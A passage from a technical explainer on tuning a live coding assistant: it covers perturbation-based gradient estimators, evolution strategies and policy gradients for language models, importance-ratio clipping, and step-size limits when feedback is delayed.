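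The objective may also drift. If the kept share shifts up or down by 0.03 from one day to the next, as it might when a weekend begins, the shift adds 0.6 or −0.6 to the estimate. The standard deviation then rises to about 0.65, which is still far below 12. *Boosting One-Point Derivative-Free Online Optimization via Residual Feedback* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version. When $h$ is small, its bound on the average squared size of an estimate is proportional to $dV^2/h^2$, where $V$ limits the typical change in the objective between rounds. The bound for the plain one-point estimator uses the largest value the objective can take instead of $V$.

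| Estimator | How the operator uses the traffic | Standard deviation of the slope | Days needed to match one split day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point | Half at 0.35 and half at 0.25 on the same day | 0.1 | 1 |
| Residual | Whole days, stable objective | 0.25 | 6 |
| Residual | Whole days, objective shifts by 0.03 a day | 0.65 | 44 |
| One-point | Whole days | 12 | About 15,000 |

### When two settings can run at once

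Splitting the traffic also removes the drift, because a shift of 0.03 affects both halves equally and cancels in the difference. An operator can split traffic when each user or session can have its own setting and one user's setting doesn't affect another's results. The assistant roughly meets these conditions, though programmers who work on the same code could influence each other's outcomes.

Other systems can use only one setting at a time. *SelfTune*, a Microsoft framework, adjusts the number of jobs a task scheduler runs at once. Microsoft uses it on tens of thousands of machines, where tuning this parameter has raised throughput by up to 20%. A machine can't have two such limits at the same time, though an operator with many similar machines could try different limits on different ones. Splitting is also impossible if a trial changes the system, as when a price rise changes what customers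 expect to pay. According to Zhang and colleagues, two-point estimates for such systems are possible only in simulation, where the experimenter can reset the system between trials.

Measuring the two settings on different days can bias the estimate. Suppose the operator serves 0.25 on Monday and 0.35 on Tuesday, and the kept share rises by 0.03 overnight for some unrelated reason. The estimate is then $(0.62 - 0.61)/0.10 = +0.1$ on average, which has the wrong sign. Choosing the order at random turns this bias into noise, as long as the kept share shifts equally at both thresholds. If the slope has also changed, the estimate is on average midway between the old slope and the new one, so it is still biased for the new slope.

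If the operator can choose a threshold separately for each session, even the one-point formula becomes usable. Averaged over 10,000 sessions with random thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.15 instead of 12. Subtracting 0.60 from each session's score reduces this to 0.1, the same as for the split day. The main weakness of the whole-day design is therefore that it makes only one random choice per day.

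### How large a perturbation to make

A small perturbation amplifies noise, because the operator divides the measured difference by $h$. A large one adds bias, because the estimate follows the smoothed objective instead of the real one. If the slope of $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the two gradients differ by at most $Lh$. Suppose $L = 1$ for the assistant, so that moving the threshold by 0.1 changes the slope by no more than 0.1:

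| $h$ | Thresholds tried | Noise after one split day | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 and 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The sum of squared noise and squared worst-case bias is smallest when $h = \sqrt{s/2L}$, where $s$ is the standard error of the measured difference. For one day's traffic, this gives $h = 0.07$. The best $h$ shrinks slowly with more data, halving only when the operator has 16 times as many sessions.

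This calculation leaves out the trial's effect on users. As long as the objective is nearly linear, the gain at 0.25 offsets the loss at 0.35, so the split barely reduces the amount of kept code. But the fault rate rises by an unknown amount at 0.25, so staying within the safety limit may require a smaller perturbation than would be best statistically.

### What the bounds promise as parameters are added

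If the operator could see the true gradient after each round, ordinary gradient steps on a convex objective would keep the regret over $n$ rounds to a multiple of $\sqrt n$. For the one-point estimator, Flaxman and colleagues prove a bound that grows as $n^{5/6}$ for any bounded convex objective, and as $d\,n^{3/4}$ if the objective's slope is also limited. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds under the $\sqrt n$ bound, 10,000 times as many under the $n^{3/4}$ bound, and a million times as many under the $n^{5/6}$ bound.

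The objective may change from round to round, and an adversary may even choose the changes, but the whole sequence must be fixed in advance. Users who change their behaviour in response to earlier settings break that assumption. The bound is also very loose. For a year of the assistant's sessions (3.65 million), the $n^{5/6}$ version allows an average loss of about 12 percentage points per session, while the operator is trying to gain one point.

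Residual feedback doesn't improve the growth rate in general. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for it that also grows as $n^{3/4}$, but their bound depends on how fast the objective changes, not on how large it is. Methods that use ellipsoids to narrow down the location of the optimum can achieve slower growth in $n$, but they require heavy computation and their bounds grow faster with $d$.

Another way to compare the estimators is to count the measurements they need to come within a gap $\gamma$ of the best value. For a smooth convex objective, leaving out constants, the proven bounds are:

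| Estimator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point, same noise in both measurements | $d/\gamma$ | $d/\gamma^2$ |
| Two-point, independent noise | – | $d^2/\gamma^3$ |
| One-point | – | $d^2/\gamma^3$ |
| Residual | $d/\gamma^{3/2}$ | $d^2/\gamma^3$ |

The noise-free residual bound comes from *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (Ye and Chang, 2025), which shows that linear dependence is possible when the objective has no noise. The earlier analysis had given $d^3/\gamma^{3/2}$. Ye and Chang kept the residual algorithm but drew directions uniformly instead of from a normal distribution. The best bias bound available for the normal distribution had grown as $d^{3/2}$. They then proved convergence for the smoothed objective and extended the result to the real one. For convex objectives with limited slope and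 possible kinks, they obtained $d/\gamma^2$, which matches the best two-point method. Their result for smooth objectives applies only to runs longer than some multiple of $d^4$ steps, where $d^4$ is 100 million for a system with 100 parameters.

When measurements are noisy, the general bound still grows as $d^2$. Subtracting the last measurement removes the level of the objective, but the two measurements have separate errors that add up. Ye and Chang get linear growth in $d$ for least-squares problems (fitting a line or plane to data) if the noise in the gradient stays fixed as $d$ grows.

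A laboratory can avoid independent noise by testing both settings on identical examples, but a live system normally has it because different people supply the two measurements. So the last three rows of the table apply to the assistant, and with $d = 1$ they all give $1/\gamma^3$. The bounds don't distinguish between estimators whose standard deviations on whole-day or split-day traffic range from 0.1 to 12, because the difference is in the constants.

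### Perturbing large language models

Researchers have tuned all the weights of language models this way, even though the models have billions of parameters and a bound that grows with $d^2$ would seem to rule it out. They did so on fixed sets of problems rather than with live users. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which fine-tunes a language model with two-point estimates. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the gradient, requires storing many intermediate results. MeZO only runs the model, so it needs little more memory than ordinary use.

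MeZO's drawback is that its gradient estimates are noisy. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) explains that their variance grows with the number of perturbed parameters. Averaging over past estimates helps, and *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports reaching MeZO's final loss on three models with about 70% fewer runs of the model. But *StructZO* (2026) describes slow convergence and a persistent gap to methods that calculate gradients.

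*Evolution strategies* use more perturbations per update. The trainer creates $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. The update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, u_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R} ,$$

where $u_i$ is a list of standard normal draws, $R_i$ is the score of the model with weights $x_t + hu_i$, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ scores. This is the one-point estimator with the group's average score as the reference value, rescaled so that the scores always have the same spread.

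*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tuned all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters using only 30 perturbations per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller models. On Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best result from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that randomises the model's outputs and calculates gradients by backpropagation, was 32.5%.

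Results on other tasks are mixed. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks separately. After 300 updates, evolution strategies beat GRPO on every task, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on school mathematics with the same amount of computation for each method. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more than evolution strategies did on all three models, and evolution strategies slightly lowered it on the largest. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer.

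### Why so few perturbations are enough

In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the useful one (*Hyper-ES*, 2026), so it's surprising that 30 of them can help. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and scored every perturbed copy on the same 800 problems. The current model kept improving even though nearly all the copies did worse than it for most of the run, so they concluded that the method doesn't work by finding a few lucky copies that beat the current model.

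Their explanation starts from the fact that random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length. The objective curves downwards around the current model, and this lowers the scores of all the copies by about the same amount. Subtracting the group's average removes the shared loss, and the remaining differences partly reflect the slope. The researchers also tried smaller perturbations, which did produce copies better than the current model, but training progressed more slowly. Tiny changes to the weights make the score jump about irregularly, and with small perturbations these jumps drown out the slope. In their model of the process, the best perturbation size is

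$$h_* = \left(\frac{2 s^2}{\operatorname{tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4} ,$$

where $s$ is the size of the irregular jumps and $\operatorname{tr}(Q^2)$ measures the total curvature. The trade-off resembles the one for the assistant's threshold: noise favours large perturbations and curvature favours small ones.

Averaging over the group then keeps the useful part of the update at length $\alpha$ while shrinking the random part to $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$. With seven billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the model still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. This does little harm because most directions barely affect the model's performance. That also helps explain why the classical bounds, which count every parameter, are so pessimistic here. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer perturbations. Cutting the number from 64 to 16 lowered training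 reward by 3.5 points for a half-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.3 for a three-billion-parameter model.

However, Hoy and colleagues show that the irrelevant movement accumulates like a random walk, with a squared length of about $\alpha^2 dT/N$ after $T$ updates. For their four-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO.

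Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. After Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in turn, the one trained with evolution strategies had lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Ba and colleagues also found that the parameters moved more than 40 times as far as with GRPO, but performance on other tasks largely survived. Neither experiment ran for months, whereas an operator who updates a live model several times a day would keep increasing $T$, and so the distance from the model that was originally tested.

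### What live traffic would change

Serving many perturbed models at once used to be impractical because each copy needed its own set of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices. The copies can then share most of the computation and run at up to 91% of the speed of a single unperturbed model. In principle, an operator could give thousands of users slightly different models at the same time.

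If live tuning behaved like the Sudoku training, nearly every user who received a perturbed model would get worse service than the current model provides, even as the current model improved.

The scores would also be noisier. Dailey and colleagues' copies all attempted the same problems with no randomness in their answers, whereas live copies would serve different people with different requests. Even in the laboratory, Ba and colleagues found that two-point estimates had no advantage over one-point estimates when the model generated fresh answers for each measurement, because the errors in the two measurements no longer cancelled reliably.

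If the coding assistant's operator divided a day's 10,000 sessions among 30 perturbed models, each model would serve about 333 sessions, and its kept share would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. If the true shares differed by about one point, Dailey and colleagues' formula implies that this noise would cut the useful part of the update to about 35% of its noise-free length and leave the length of the random part unchanged.

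## Estimating a gradient from randomised outputs

A language model samples each token from probabilities that it calculates from its weights, so it can answer the same request differently each time, even if the operator doesn't perturb it. *Policy gradient* methods, a form of reinforcement learning, use this variation. The *policy* is the rule that assigns each possible output a probability, written $\pi_\theta(a)$ for output $a$ and parameters $\theta$.

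### The policy-gradient identity

Consider one situation, such as a half-written line of code. If $R(a)$ is the average reward of output $a$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a) .$$

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is $\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a)$. The operator can't add this up directly, because it includes the rewards of outputs that no user has seen. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi$ can be replaced with $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$:

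$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] .$$

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over the outputs the system produces, weighted by how often it produces them. To estimate it, the operator serves an output, waits for its reward, multiplies the reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averages the products over many sessions. The gradient of the log-probability is computed by backpropagation through the model. The reward can come from any source, since the method needs only its value.

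Several groups derived this estimator in the 1960s, one of them for designing nuclear reactors, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). Ronald Williams brought it to reinforcement learning in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

Suppose the coding assistant has two completions for a common situation and shows each half the time. Programmers keep completion A in 61% of sessions and completion B in 59%. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of A, which makes $\nabla \log \pi$ equal to $+\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. The estimate averages

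$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.61 \cdot \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \cdot 0.59 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.005 ,$$

which is the true gradient. It is positive, so training shifts probability towards A.

### Subtracting a reference reward

In this example, every kept B pushes the parameter towards B as hard as a kept A pushes it towards A. The right direction emerges only because A is kept slightly more often. As with the one-point estimator, subtracting a reference value $b$ reduces this noise. It adds no bias because probabilities always sum to one:

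$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on the output chosen. The difference $R - b$ is called the *advantage*. With $b = 0.60$, the standard deviation of one session's estimate falls from 0.39 to 0.24, so the operator needs about 2,400 sessions instead of 6,000 to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

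A reference that varies with the situation works even better. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average reward of several responses to the same request. Operators can rarely make that comparison on live requests, so they have to train a second model to predict the reward or settle for a cruder average.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 Jain described how Cursor used policy gradients to make Tab interrupt people less. GitHub Copilot had used a separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to hide unpromising suggestions. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions, so that the decision could use what the model had learned about code.

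Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25 .$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise shows nothing. Rewards of $1-c$ and $-c$ set the break-even point at any chosen $c$. The coding assistant's current threshold of 0.30 corresponds to rewards of 0.70 and −0.30. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

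Suggestions near the break-even point give a very weak signal. A suggestion with a 26% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.01, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44, so it must be shown about 1,900 times before the standard error falls to 0.01. Cursor has enough traffic for this. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next training step, and Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, assuming they arrive at a steady rate.

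The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. With a starting acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. Jain doesn't report the starting rate or a margin of error.

Silence earns a reward of 0 whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion. If Tab wrongly became almost certain to stay silent in some situation, it would collect almost no feedback that could correct the mistake.

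RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop for code completion, with an A/B test of the acceptance rate before the new model goes into production.

### Reweighting older data

The identity holds only for outputs sampled from the version that the operator is updating. After one update, the existing logs come from an older version. Cursor deploys each new version of Tab and Composer quickly to collect fresh data. An operator who can't do that has to correct for the difference between the version that produced the logs and the one being updated.

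Suppose an old version showed a certain suggestion half the time and the current version shows it 80% of the time. Showings are then too rare in the old logs. The operator can count each one $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times and each silence $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[g(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\, g(a)\right] ,$$

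because the old probability cancels. The fraction is the *importance ratio*. Here $g$ can be any quantity, including the gradient estimate for one output.

The correction works only if the old version had some chance of producing every output that the new one can produce. Many systems break this rule by using cut-offs that exclude the least likely tokens. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, switched off one such cut-off in their experiments for this reason. The ratio also corrects only for changes in the system, not for changes in how people use it, such as programmers moving on to different work since the old data came in.

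Long outputs have a worse problem. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new version makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the response's ratio is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$. If it makes each token of another 500-token response 1% less likely, that response's ratio is about 0.0066. The first response would count about 22,000 times as much as the second.

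The ratios still average one, but as outputs get longer, nearly all of them shrink towards zero and a few become enormous. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical ratio for a 500-token response is about 0.08, and 10,000 reweighted responses are worth about 67 fresh ones. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies the same effect in training on stale data, where large whole-response ratios make the gradient estimate much more variable.

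### Clipping and its bias

The usual remedy is to limit the ratio. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method known as PPO, which maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big) ,$$

where $r$ is the importance ratio, $A$ the advantage and $\epsilon$ usually about 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If an output did better than expected, training raises its probability until $r$ reaches 1.2, after which the output stops influencing the update. If it did worse, its influence ends at 0.8. An output whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its influence, so training can still correct it.

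Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39, because on one task training made the robot perform far worse than the random policy.

Clipping makes the estimate less noisy but biased. In the earlier example, ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 become 1.2 and 0.8. After reweighting, the suggestion counts as if the current version showed it 60% of the time, when it actually shows it 80% of the time. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that this simple kind of clipping pulls the new probability back to within a fixed percentage of the old one. PPO's version can remove an output's influence altogether.

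PPO and GRPO also apply the ratio to each token separately, so a ratio of 1.01 stays 1.01 however long the response is. This avoids the enormous products, but it ignores how likely the current model is to generate the preceding tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that importance ratios correct a distribution only by averaging over many samples, whereas each position in a response supplies a single token. They argue that token ratios therefore mostly add noise. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response and takes its geometric mean over the tokens:

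$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|} ,$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in response $y$. They clip $s$ at 0.0003 below one and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO runs they tested against. That sounds extremely strict, but over 500 tokens it allows the whole response's ratio to range from about 0.86 to 1.22. GSPO discarded roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of computation.

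### How stale can the data be?

Laboratories train on stale data to save time. One set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, and a strict limit on staleness leaves one set idle, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains. The laboratories' experiments are the best available evidence of how staleness affects a large model, though nearly all of them use mathematics problems with checkable answers.

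Stale data harms training with standard methods. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older data led to more clipped tokens, less stable training and a faster loss of variety in the model's outputs, which is a problem for a method that learns from variety. Yang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in how often the response-generating copy received new weights. The test score stayed near 0.30 when the copy received them after every update, but peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 when it received them after every eight. Yang and colleagues also point out that clipping checks only the token the model chose, so the probabilities of all the other tokens can drift unchecked.

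However, old data may still contain most of the useful information. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) trained models on responses at least 256 updates old. With ordinary clipping, the models learned slowly and ended up less accurate. Without clipping, they at first did much better, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. In a sample of 90 million tokens, those with the most extreme ratios tended to come from points where the model had been unsure what to write, and other research suggests that models learn most from such points. Clipping was therefore removing some of the most informative data. The paper's alternative drops the most extreme tokens only until the average squared log-ratio falls below 0.04. This cut the share of clipped tokens from 1.22% to 0.06% and matched the accuracy of training on fresh data.

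Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went further and made 1,024 updates from each batch of responses. They traced the collapse to the later tokens of badly scored responses. Training makes the tokens in such a response less likely, until the current model would almost never write its opening. Each token's ratio ignores how unlikely the preceding tokens have become, so training keeps adjusting the later tokens at full strength. Removing only the tokens whose probability had fallen sharply didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the ones after them did. The final method discards a bad response entirely if any of its tokens has a ratio below a very small limit. It equalled or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average.

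Even with a correct ratio, the advantage estimates can be out of date. *COPC* (2026) notes that a token's advantage depends on how the response continued, and the old model wrote that continuation. An early step may have looked bad only because the old model couldn't complete the rest of the task.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how staleness interacts with the step size. They trained two small Llama models with GRPO and no extra correction for staleness, and recorded how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed:

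| Step size | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the step size multiplied by the interval, so an operator who doubles the interval should roughly halve the step size. Among the runs that collapsed, only the step size affected when it happened, so a smaller step might only delay collapse. With an interval of 32, a step size of $10^{-7}$ led to collapse after 320 updates, while $8 \times 10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. The timings are coarse because Song and colleagues recorded a collapse only when the generating copy received new weights. Most settings also had only one run.

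Unstable runs often improved before they collapsed, so a week of rising rewards would not show that an operator's settings for a live system were safe. Song and colleagues tracked growing agreement between successive gradients as a warning sign, but it sometimes appeared only shortly before the collapse.

With hourly updates, the coding assistant's data would be about 24 updates old. Laboratories have coped with delays of far more updates, but they got their rewards by checking answers against known solutions. The operator's rewards come from people, whose habits may change as the model changes.

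### Perturbing parameters or randomising outputs

| | Perturbing parameters | Randomising outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The setting or the weights | The output, with the same weights |
| What the operator must know | Which setting produced which result | The probability of each output, and its gradient |
| Hard thresholds | Work | Give a wrong answer unless softened |
| Main source of extra noise | Many parameters changed at once | Many random choices sharing one reward |
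| What users receive | Altered versions of the system | Ordinary outputs of the current version |

Perturbation is the natural choice for a threshold. The assistant's cut-off is strict, so its probability of showing any given suggestion is either 0 or 1. Moving the threshold slightly doesn't change that probability unless the suggestion is exactly at the threshold, so the policy-gradient estimate is always zero, although the true slope is −0.2. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a related example in which the parameter sets the upper end of a range of random numbers. Their average rises with a slope of ½, but the estimator returns −½.

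The operator could soften the threshold by showing a suggestion with score $q$ with probability

$$\pi(\text{show}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q-x)/w}} ,$$

where $x$ is the threshold and $w$ sets the width of the transition. With $w = 0.025$, a suggestion scored 0.35 appears 88% of the time and one scored 0.20 about 2% of the time. If each session has at most one suggestion and the slope stays near −0.2, a day's estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the split day. In most sessions the score is far from the threshold, so $\nabla \log \pi$ is close to zero and the outcome adds almost no noise. The split-day comparison includes all of those outcomes, even though both thresholds would have led to the same action.

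But the operator can get about the same precision from the split day by logging every score and comparing only the sessions with a suggestion scored between 0.25 and 0.35. This needs no gradient of a log-probability, and the operator never shows a suggestion scored below 0.25, which helps limit faults.

For a large model in live use, randomising the outputs usually works better than perturbing the weights. The model already produces randomised outputs, their probabilities are available, and backpropagation calculates how each of the model's billions of weights affected those probabilities. Perturbing the weights would give most users a worse model than the current one. Perturbation has an advantage when one reward follows thousands of tokens, because it makes a single random change for the whole task, whereas a policy gradient spreads the reward over every token. It is also the only one of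 the two methods available when the operator can run a model but can't see its probabilities or calculate its gradients.

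## Updating when feedback arrives late

If the coding assistant's operator updates the threshold every hour, each score it receives is for the threshold used 24 updates earlier. Importance ratios can reweight old outputs to match a newer version, but they can't supply results that haven't arrived. The operator therefore has to either wait for newer scores or update using old ones.

### How delay makes tuning unstable

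Near the best setting, the slope of a smooth objective is roughly proportional to the distance from that setting. Let $x(t)$ be the distance after $t$ updates, $a$ the curvature (how fast the slope changes) and $\eta$ the step size. A gradient step that uses a slope measured $d$ updates ago is then

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - q\,x(t-d), \qquad q = \eta a .$$

From here on, $d$ is the delay, not the number of parameters.

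Without delay, each update multiplies the distance by $1-q$, so the distance shrinks whenever $q$ is between 0 and 2. With a delay of 24, even $q = 0.1$ is too large. Suppose the threshold has been 1 away from the best setting for a day. The next 25 updates all use that old distance, and each moves the threshold by 0.1. The threshold reaches the best setting at the tenth update, but the operator can't see this in the data until 24 updates later, when the threshold is 1.95 past the best setting. The next swing, in the opposite direction, is even larger.

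At the stability limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Trying a solution of the form $x(t) = z^t$ gives

$$z^d(1-z) = q .$$

A steady swing means $z = e^{i\varphi}$, a complex number of length 1 that turns by an angle $\varphi$ at each update. Then $1-z$ has length $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ and angle $\varphi/2 - \pi/2$. Since $q$ is a positive number, the angles on the left must cancel, so $d\varphi + \varphi/2 - \pi/2 = 0$ and $\varphi = \pi/(2d+1)$. Comparing lengths gives the limit:

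$$q < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right) .$$

| Delay in updates | With hourly updates | $q$ must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate results | 2 |
| 1 | One hour | 1 |
| 24 | One day | 0.064 |
| 168 | One week | 0.0093 |

When delays are long, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe step. Song and colleagues' training runs on stale data followed much the same rule. At the largest safe step, the threshold takes $2(2d+1)$ updates to rise and fall once, which is 98 hours for the assistant, so a threshold that rises and falls about every four days is a sign that the steps are too large.

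A stable rule can still overshoot the target. A threshold that starts from rest never overshoots if $q$ is at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$, or 0.015 for a delay of 24. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses a simpler limit, $q \le 1/(2d)$, or 0.021 for the same delay, which guarantees stability but still allows overshoot. If the assistant's curvature is 1, these limits apply to the step size itself. But the operator doesn't know the curvature, and if it were 4, the step size would have to be four times smaller.

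Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the step-size limit for neural networks trained on many machines, some of which send their gradients late. With many parameters, the direction in which the loss curves most sharply sets the limit. To test the formula, they trained an image classifier until it converged, then added delay and searched for the largest step size at which it stayed at that solution. This step size was inversely proportional to the delay, as predicted. In numerical calculations with random delays, the same relation held for the average delay.

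Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one, usually speeds up training, but Giladi and colleagues found that it lowers the stability limit when gradients are late. They recommend turning ordinary momentum off when delays are long. *DREAM* (Gürbüzbalaban, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two standard forms of momentum can't keep their full speed-up under any fixed delay. Its method restores the full speed-up by measuring the gradient at a point far ahead of the current setting. At a delay of 24, the distance to that point is 48.5 times the length of the last move. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a live system users would have to receive the setting at that point.

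### Waiting, or updating in blocks

The simplest remedy is for the operator to use one threshold for a day, then wait another day for the last scores before updating it. Each update is then based on a full day's scores, but the operator can make only about 180 updates a year.

If every measurement were exact, waiting for each gradient before updating again would lose little. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues cite a proof that a delay of $d$ multiplies the number of rounds needed in the worst case by about $d+1$, even for methods that use every stale gradient. A method that waits can match this to within a constant factor. Live measurements are noisy, however, so the operator should at least average the results that arrive during the wait.

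*Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the central setting fixed for a block of $K$ rounds, tries a fresh random perturbation in each round, and updates at the end of the block with all the estimates received so far. Over a block, the useful part of the estimates adds up in proportion to $K$, while the random part grows only as $\sqrt K$. The delay also spans fewer updates. For one parameter, the paper sets $K$ to the square root of the number of rounds, which for a year of hourly rounds is 94 hours. With a day's delay, only the last quarter of each block's results would arrive too late for the update at the end of that block.

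The drawback is that the central threshold stays fixed for four days even if the first day's results are bad. Wan and colleagues also note that blocks lengthen every delay to at least one block, so results that arrive quickly can't be used quickly.

An older method rotates through $d+1$ separate tuners, where $d$ is the feedback delay. With a delay of 24 hours, the assistant would have 25 thresholds, each used every 25th hour, so each tuner would receive the result of its last turn before its next one. But each tuner would learn from only a twenty-fifth of the data. For a large model, the operator would also have to store 25 versions of the weights.

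### Applying each result on arrival

The operator can instead update whenever a result arrives and leave the setting alone when none does. Ryabchenko and colleagues analyse this rule by putting the results in order of arrival. Let $z_n$ be the setting in use just before the $n$th result arrives, and $f_n$ the objective in the round that produced that result. If $m_n$ other results arrived while this one was pending, then the result belongs to the older setting $z_{n-m_n}$. If $G$ is the steepest slope of the objective, the regret over $T$ rounds satisfies

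$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \underbrace{\sum_{n=1}^{T}\big(f_n(x^*) - f_n(z_n)\big)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{G\sum_{n=1}^{T}\big|z_n - z_{n-m_n}\big|}_{\text{drift}} .$$

The learning term is the regret the method would have if each result had arrived immediately. The drift term allows for how far the setting moved during the wait. For example, if the assistant's threshold moves by 0.01 a day and the slope is 0.2, drift adds at most 0.2 percentage points of regret, or 20 sessions a day.

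This split holds because the served setting's regret equals the current setting's regret plus the difference between their objective values, and that difference is at most $G$ times the distance between them. This argument doesn't need a convex objective, which is required only to bound the learning term.

The split also shows how to choose the step size. Suppose the operator could see exact slopes. Each update then moves the setting by at most $\eta G$, so a wait of $d$ updates moves it by at most $\eta d G$. If $D$ is the width of the permitted range, the standard bound on the learning term for gradient steps gives

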